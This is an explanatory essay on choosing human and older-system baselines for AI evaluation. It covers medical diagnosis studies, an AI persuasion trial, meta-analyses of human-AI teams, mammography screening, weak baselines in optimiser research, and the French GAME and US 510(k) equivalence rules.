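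Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated how such a sample would do. They took questions from five public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and used language models to rate what each question demands. They then told language models who had taken the test and what their success rate was, and asked the models to estimate the rate for the whole world's population.

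To check this method, Romero and colleagues had the models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS, where the countries and questions vary more, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on the test more like the world as a whole. They also warn that language models have Western biases.

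The estimates did expose a problem with existing scales, which assume that each step reduces the share of people who succeed by the same factor for every ability. That share appeared to fall by a factor of about 32 per step for handling large volumes of material, about 5 for knowledge, and hardly at all for comprehension, so "Level 4" represents a different difficulty for each ability.

Burnell and colleagues suggest a simpler approach: testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. This would cost more, but it would produce measurements instead of estimates. Either approach would help track AI progress but would be of little use to a hospital, whose staff are not a representative sample of adults.

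### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians on some of medicine's hardest cases. In the study, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that each began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with access to the full case file supplied the findings, and made up plausible ones when the file didn't have them. A second model marked the final diagnosis.

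MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes poor-value tests. It was compared with 21 physicians from the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked alone and were told not to use search engines, chatbots or other online sources of medical information.

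| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, standard setting | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician got 41%. The table also compares MAI-DxO with o3, the model it was built on, but that comparison got much less attention. In its standard setting, MAI-DxO was 62 points more accurate than the physicians but only about 3 points more accurate than o3. Someone who already had o3 would mainly have gained cheaper testing.

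Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks, colleagues or other core resources of modern medicine. They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions, and pointed out that the journal chooses its cases because they are unusual.

Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the cases are online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, not that of any AI tools they used. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) called the result "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

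The small sample of physicians isn't a major weakness, because even the best of the 21 scored about 40 points below MAI-DxO. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI's scores cover all 304, but this also matters little because MAI-DxO in its standard setting got 83.9% of those 56 right. The choice of cases is a more serious problem. None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the study couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

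Microsoft later tested the objection about resources in a new version of the study, which the journal *Science* published in October 2026. The Korean news site iNews24 reported the main results in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). MAI-DxO got 83% of the cases right, generalists without references got 22%, and physicians who could use textbooks and web searches got 36%. The ban on references had therefore lowered the doctors' score by about 14 points, which is a lot relative to 22%, but it explained less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. News reports used different comparators. The Korean report's subheading described the system as 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which is the ratio to doctors without references, while *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described it as more than twice as accurate, which fits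 the comparison with doctors who had references.

On data from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%, a ratio of only 1.7. The larger ratios come partly from using cases that most generalists get wrong.

A remaining objection is that neither version tested a specialist or a team, though in practice a generalist would refer such a patient to one. Nori and colleagues raised this themselves, asking whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams". For a large hospital, the team is surely the right comparator. It is odd to compare a simulated panel of five doctors with one real doctor and then apply the result to a place that has real panels. The lone generalist is a better comparator for a clinic where the nearest specialist is a day's travel away.

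### AI against debate champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) worked much harder to make the human side strong. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation of about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

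The researchers tested five groups of human persuaders. They picked the "selected" laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

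| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points, against control) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, while the other leads pool three. A study that made only the comparison in the first row would have reported a lead twice as large as the one over the coached debaters. The AI also beat the best individuals. The highest estimate for any one person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

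The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by about 1 point, which was small enough to be chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the difference was about 15 pence per person.

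The most obvious objection is that the test format favored the AI. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test this, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write messages about as long as the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

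Both versions are fair comparisons, but for different questions. The slowed-down AI tests whether these systems argue better than a champion who has the same time and space, and they don't seem to. The unrestricted AI shows what would happen if a campaign used one, since no campaign would make its chatbot wait a minute and a half before replying.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and so might a friend or a family doctor. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while they waited for a reply, which kept out AI-written messages but also ruled out prepared answers. Human persuaders may also do better in spoken conversation than in text. The researchers respond that text is important in its own right, because campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. They also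 cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, though that research doesn't cover in-person canvassing.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

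### When to use an unaided person

An unaided person is the right baseline for measuring an ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures searching instead if the person or the AI can search the internet. Both have to work without such tools, which is getting harder to arrange because many AI products have search and other tools built in. When researchers can't remove those tools, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system and giving people the same tools. They also say that tests of ability can't replace tests of the system in the job it will do.

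A person working alone is also the right baseline when people actually do the job without help. Someone trying to persuade a stranger in a live conversation has little chance to look things up, so the persuasion study removed less of the help people normally have than Microsoft's first study did. Nori and colleagues suggest that their results are especially relevant to clinicians in remote and poorly resourced places. That is plausible where no specialist is available, but a doctor in a remote clinic may still have a phone with a search engine and a chatbot.

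In most other jobs, people do worse without their tools, and the difference can be large. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, one radiologist answered 51% of 104 questions correctly from memory and 68% with relevant reference articles. An AI that scored 60% would have beaten this radiologist only in the test without articles.

Researchers often have a good reason to ban outside resources, since a participant who secretly uses a chatbot spoils the baseline. But they can prevent that without banning everything. They can supply textbooks offline, or allow web searches while blocking chatbots and the pages that contain the answers. If they do ban everything, they can report the result as a measure of what people know and can work out by themselves, and leave the question of whether a person or an AI system should do the job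 to a study in which people have their tools.

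## When should AI be compared with people who have tools?

An organisation deciding whether to adopt an AI system needs to know how the system would change the organisation's results. Its staff already have software, reference works and colleagues who help with hard cases, so the right comparator is usually the staff with all of these. A comparison with unaided staff would credit the AI with benefits that the organisation already gets without it.

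### Four groups and six comparisons

The most informative design tests four groups on the same cases: people alone, people with their usual tools, people with those tools and the AI, and the AI alone. This allows six pairwise comparisons, each for a different question. The table uses the invented hospital again, where clinicians working alone make 10 errors per 100 scans. They make 5 with their existing software and 4 with both that software and the new AI, while the AI alone makes 6.

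| Comparison | Question | Invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People with usual tools, against people alone | How much do the existing tools help? | 5 fewer errors |
| People with AI, against people with usual tools | Should staff get the AI? | 1 fewer |
| AI alone, against people with usual tools | Should the AI replace the staff? | 1 more |
| People with AI, against AI alone | Do staff improve on the AI's answers? | 2 fewer |
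| AI alone, against people alone | Which has more ability? | 4 fewer |
| People with AI, against people alone | How much do all the tools help together? | 6 fewer |

Researchers can leave out the comparison with people working alone if nobody does the job that way. They have less reason to leave out the comparison with the AI alone, because it needs no participants and usually costs little to run. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether people improve on the AI's answers or make them worse.

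Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers mostly compare AI alone with people alone, which encourages developers to build systems that replace people. They cite research in which making an AI as accurate as possible on its own could make people working with it less successful, because they found the AI harder to predict. They would keep standalone tests as a cheap first check and test systems with real users before deployment. This seems right for any system that people will use, because a good score for the AI alone doesn't guarantee a good result for its users.

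### Two meanings of "AI helps"

"AI helps" can mean that people do better with the AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation. It can also mean that the person and the AI together do better than either would separately, which they call synergy. With *P* standing for performance:

augmentation = *P*(person with AI) − *P*(person)

synergy = *P*(person with AI) − the higher of *P*(person) and *P*(AI)

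Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with an experiment that used equally accurate AI systems for different tasks:

| Task | Person | AI | Together | Augmentation (points) | Synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

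The AI made people more accurate at both tasks, but for hotel reviews the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are less accurate than the AI are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

Their meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems were not generative AI. Results are in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. On average, augmentation was 0.64 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Synergy averaged 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. It was also negative for tasks where people chose between fixed options. For tasks where they created something, average synergy was positive but small enough to be due to chance.

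*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and show the same pattern, with augmentation averaging 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these experiments may not be typical. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models are probably well behind current ones.

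The results varied so much between studies that neither average is a good guide to a particular workplace. The synergy figure is probably a little too low, because it comes from comparing the pair with the higher of two measured scores, and when those scores are close, which one is higher depends partly on luck.

Negative synergy is a reason to consider leaving the person out, but not always a sufficient one. If the law or safety requires a person to make the decision, the AI can't work alone, and augmentation is the right measure. Dividing the work differently may improve the results. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In the 2026 analysis, both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

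### Physicians with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a trial with three of the four groups, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and half also got OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

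Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and their usual tools, and 74% with the usual tools alone, an estimated difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 therefore added little or nothing to those tools, although it scored 92% by itself. It might have looked useful if the comparison group had worked from memory, because references raised physicians' accuracy by 14 points in Microsoft's later study.

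*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial's interval rules out a large benefit, but GPT-4 could still have given physicians a modest one. GPT-4's 92% came from a prompt that Goh and colleagues had refined over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own. Clinicians had also summarised each case in advance, so GPT-4 didn't have to interview a patient or decide which facts to record. The score shows how well GPT-4 could reason about a prepared case, and Goh and colleagues warn against taking it as support for diagnosis without a physician.

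The same kind of comparison can give a different answer for another task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, again using conventional resources alone or with GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case.

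The benefit also seems to depend on who uses the AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This fits the finding in both meta-analyses that people gain more when the AI is better at the task than they are.

### Members of the public with chatbots

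In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do in medical situations such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

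When given the full description of a case, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The conversation records show that the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People then often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions that people listed in their answers were correct only slightly more often. The models also made mistakes. Two people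 described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and current models may be much better at asking for missing symptoms. The study's lesson about comparators would still apply, because someone at home can't choose "the AI alone" when the AI has only the information they give it. For a health service considering a chatbot for patients, the relevant comparison is between people with the chatbot and people with their usual sources, and the 94.9% is an upper limit on what better communication could achieve.

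Tests with real people are expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated users for early rounds of development. Bean and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which cases real people would find hard. Simulated users may have improved since, but a developer would need to check them against real users before relying on them.

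### AI in breast cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so usual practice already includes a colleague. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that compared AI-supported reading with this standard. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each woman's scans a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

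| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening clears. The AI-supported method reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

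The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and its main claim was non-inferiority, which the researchers had defined as a rate no more than 20% higher than with two radiologists. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly met this standard. Lund University's announcement was subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

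The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs some explanation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 occurred. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the two years of follow-up without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and researchers can't tell which from a two-year trial.

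This is close to an ideal comparison for Sweden's screening programme because it tested the proposed practice against the existing one, in real patients, and counted both missed cancers and false alarms. It can't show how well the AI would do alone, or how much the AI would add where only one radiologist reads each scan.

Other trials have tested those arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, which compared several ways of reading the same women's scans. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). In a Korean study of a programme where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review averages the results of the Korean study and the two Swedish trials but advises against using that average,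 because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

The version of the AI matters too. The large Swedish trial used Transpara version 1.7. In a later comparison on past scans, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 93.5% for version 2.1. A clinic that applied the trial's rule with the newer version would send a different set of scans to a second radiologist.

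### When the control group also uses AI

People's usual tools increasingly include AI. Druart (2026) notes that one in five UK primary care physicians reported using ChatGPT a year after its launch. In the rheumatology trial, 31 of the 34 students in the control group had used language models before. If Bean and colleagues repeated their study now and let the control group use its normal sources, many participants in that group would probably use a chatbot.

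When members of a control group use the treatment that researchers meant to withhold, the trial is contaminated. If using the AI has the same effect on everyone, then:

observed difference = effect of using the AI × (share of the AI group using it − share of the control group using it)

Suppose an AI raises scores by 10 points. If everyone in a trial's AI group uses it and 30% of the control group secretly does too, the trial will find a difference of 7 points. If everyone in the control group uses it, the difference will be zero, however useful the AI is.

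Contamination is different from a change in usual practice, although both shrink the measured difference. If a hospital's doctors already use chatbots, a control group that uses them accurately represents usual practice there. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who had run trials of AI assistance, and shifting baselines were among the recurring problems they described.

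One remedy is to record what people use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings. It recommends comparing the groups as assigned, whatever people used, and then estimating the effect of use as a check. In the example, researchers would divide the 7 points by 0.7 to recover the 10. This works only if assignment affects scores solely through use of the AI. If the effect varies between people, the result applies only to those whose use depended on their group, not to enthusiasts who would have used AI anyway. Recording also intrudes on participants' privacy, and software on a study computer can't detect a chatbot on someone's phone.

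Another remedy is to block access. This is fairly easy in a short session, such as the supervised hour in Goh and colleagues' trial, but harder in ordinary work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o assistant with 103 clinical officers and about 9,700 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant was built into the clinics' record system, and only the logins of officers in the AI group gave access to it. The researchers assigned officers rather than patients to the groups because an officer who used the AI for one patient might apply what they had learned to the next.

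That precaution meant the researchers had to plan for 50% more patients, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and each additional one provides less information. Some contamination was still possible, since a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access and officers in the same clinic could discuss cases.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI improved the officers' notes and treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues point out that the clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the assistant might help more where usual care is worse.

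Blocking AI can also change who takes part and which tasks they submit. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software developers to do some tasks without AI, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Even if a ban is perfectly enforced, the trial compares AI with a way of working that may no longer exist.

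The third remedy is to change the question. Researchers can let the control group use whatever it normally uses, including AI, and measure what the new system adds. They can also compare policies on AI use, rather than AI with no AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, that randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on language models and 912 to a permissive one. The researchers compared reviews of the same 940 papers. This comparison can show the effect of changing the policy, even if some reviewers break the rules, but not the effect of AI on a review.

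When the control group can use AI tools, the difference between the groups will usually be smaller, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. The result also goes out of date as people's habits change, so researchers need to report which AI tools the control group used and how often.

A buyer can usually accept the drawbacks of comparing a new system with staff who use chatbots, because its staff will keep using them whether or not it adopts the system. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has improved medicine needs a control group without any AI, and it will have trouble finding doctors willing to join one.

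## What does it show to beat an older system?

Developers usually compare a new model with an older one, most often their own. They still have the old model, so they can run both on the same test and grade the answers the same way. Many of their customers already use the old model and only have to decide whether to upgrade. A model can also get worse at one task while improving at another, and the comparison helps developers catch this before release.

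Beating the old model shows progress, but the new one may still not be good enough for the job. Suppose a company announces a model that gives 50% fewer harmful answers than its last one. If harmful answers fell from 400 to 200 per 1,000 test requests, the new model still gives harmful answers to one in five test requests.

In breast screening, version 2.1 of Transpara gave its top score to more cancers than version 1.7 did, so the product had improved. But that comparison couldn't show whether either version was good enough to replace a second radiologist. The Swedish trial could show this for version 1.7, the only version it tested, because its comparator was two radiologists.

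The choice of test can also make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose both models fail at random on 10% of requests. The developer collects 100 requests on which the old model failed and tries them on the new one, which fails on about 10. This looks like a 90% reduction in failures. But the old model would also fail on only about 10 if the developer ran it on the same requests again, which is another example of regression to the mean.

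### Weak baselines

Researchers who invent a new machine-learning method also have to show that it beats an old one, and they often make the old one too easy to beat. They may spend weeks tuning their own method's hyperparameters, which are settings that someone has to choose, but copy the old method's settings from an earlier paper. They can also give the new method more computing power.

The physicists Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method at solving equations of fluid flow, and found that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Their paper, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), recommends comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and choosing an efficient standard method as the comparator. A program that runs ten times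 as fast but gives a rougher answer may have no advantage, since the old method also runs faster at lower accuracy.

Language-model research has a similar history with optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. The inventors of one called LAMB claimed that it outperformed the older Adam when the model processed many examples at once. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and got a loss of 1.277, compared with 1.342 for LAMB. (Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

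More recent papers claim that new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a later version of Adam and the long-standing default. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these alternatives against a well-tuned AdamW. They measured speed by the amount of training text needed:

speedup = text AdamW needs to reach a given loss ÷ text the new optimiser needs

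The researchers tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time until no further change reduced the loss much. This took too much computation for their largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so they extrapolated the best settings from smaller models.

| New optimiser | Claimed speedup | Speedup over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
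| MARS | 2× | Below 1.2× on average for optimisers of its type |
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× on small models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× on small models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion |

Several of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. This gain was as large as those claimed for many of the new optimisers. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim was the closest to the corrected figure.

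A speedup of 2 halves the training text needed, while a speedup of 1.1 saves about 9%. The faster optimisers also need up to 10% more computing per step, even when well programmed, which could cancel most of the computing saved at 1.2 billion parameters. Models of that size trained with them did no better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, so a researcher who stops early can report the wrong one as better.

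The correction may have gone slightly too far. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that Muon, Soap and a related optimiser kept a speedup of around 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, if researchers adjusted the settings properly as models grew. Wen and colleagues had checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Their comparisons on larger models may therefore have slightly disadvantaged the new optimisers, the reverse of the weak-baseline problem, but neither study supports a twofold gain.

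If a developer compares two finished models but gives only the new one a carefully written prompt and a long time to reason, the result combines the effect of the model with the effects of the prompt and the time. A fair test of the models would put equal effort and computing into both.

### Rules that use the older system as the standard

To be approved under some safety rules, a new system must match or improve on an older one. European railway engineers call one such rule GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". French law uses a near-synonym, GAME, meaning "overall at least equivalent". A 2017 decree applies it to trams, metros and other guided public transport, according to *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French agency that oversees their safety.

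Under this rule, engineers choose an existing system that does the same job in similar conditions and use its record to decide how often each dangerous failure may happen in the new one. *Railway applications* (2001), a European technical report, notes that methods of this kind don't explicitly calculate the resulting risk to passengers. This avoids the need to agree on an acceptable number of deaths, but it also means that a new line can be as dangerous as the old one.

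The word "overall" is ambiguous and could allow a new signalling system that prevents many collisions but causes a few more accidents at the doors. But *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the French rule more strictly, saying that the changes must not introduce new risks or increase existing ones. AI often fails in ways that the system it replaces did not, so many AI systems that reduce total harm would not meet the stricter version.

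GAME also needs a suitable older system, which may not exist. France now applies the rule to automated road transport. For innovative systems with no acceptable reference and no applicable standard, STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* sets out a detailed risk analysis instead.

The United States has a similar rule for medical devices. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an older device already legally on sale. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) explains the test. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be "as safe and effective" as the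 predicate. The balance of benefits and risks doesn't have to be identical, so the FDA can accept a device with somewhat more risk or less benefit than the predicate after weighing its benefits against its risks.

The predicate may itself have been cleared through the 510(k) route by comparison with an earlier device, in a chain that can go back to devices on sale before May 1976. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 memorandum, warned that judging equivalence too narrowly would delay useful devices, while judging it too broadly would let devices with new risks onto the market without adequate control.

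### Predicates of AI medical devices

Nearly all medical AI in the US is authorised through the 510(k) route. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) used this route. Some authorisations are for new versions of the same product. Only 40 used De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with no predicate, but 22 of those opened categories in which the FDA later cleared another 181 devices.

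Some predicates look for a different condition from the device being cleared. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2024), Youssef, Fronk and colleagues traced the predicates of 98 AI devices that help doctors triage, detect or diagnose disease in medical images. They found no mismatch in function among the 73 that only triaged or only detected. The other 25 all traced back to two devices, one for breast lesions and one for broken bones. The FDA cleared two breast-cancer detectors as equivalent to the fracture detector, and a detector of collapsed lungs as equivalent to a later fracture detector. Software that looks for heart disease on ultrasound had a breast-lesion system as its predicate.

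One of those two breast-cancer detectors was Transpara, and eight other breast devices later claimed equivalence to it. Comparing the accuracy of a breast-cancer detector with that of a fracture detector isn't meaningful, so the predicate provided no useful standard for Transpara's accuracy. Transpara nevertheless did well in the Swedish trial, which compared a later use of it with two radiologists. A device with an irrelevant predicate can still be good, but the evidence that it works has to come from another source.

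Other predicates contain no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 came directly from non-AI predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found a similar share in 2024, when 50 of 141 different predicates did not use AI. The median predicate was only 2.2 years old, and 137 of the 141 had themselves come through 510(k).

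Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, uses the term "predicate creep" for the accumulated effect of small changes along a chain of predicates, the older devices to which new ones are compared. One example is WRDensity, an AI system for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020. Its chain of predicates mixes AI and non-AI devices and goes back to at least 1991. Kim argues that the equivalence test suits catheters better than AI, because two catheters with the same dimensions behave alike, while two AI models with the same design and training data may not. The article cites a review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology were less accurate on data from outside their development datasets, a few by more than 20%.

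Kim wants the FDA to treat medical AI more like drugs or to create a new centre for it. But the article goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route that requires no testing. The FDA can ask for performance data when a device's technology differs from its predicate's, and those data can include clinical trials, though they usually don't. Many differences are also minor. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* looked at 24 intensive-care devices cleared through 510(k). Most differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a better algorithm or a different patient group, but three had predicates for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

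These studies traced the devices' intended uses and didn't measure their accuracy, so they don't show that devices got worse along the chains. Recalls provide only indirect evidence. Of the 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024, 60 were involved in recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's summary *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found more recalls among devices that lacked information on supporting clinical studies. That is only a correlation, and a recall also depends on someone noticing the fault.

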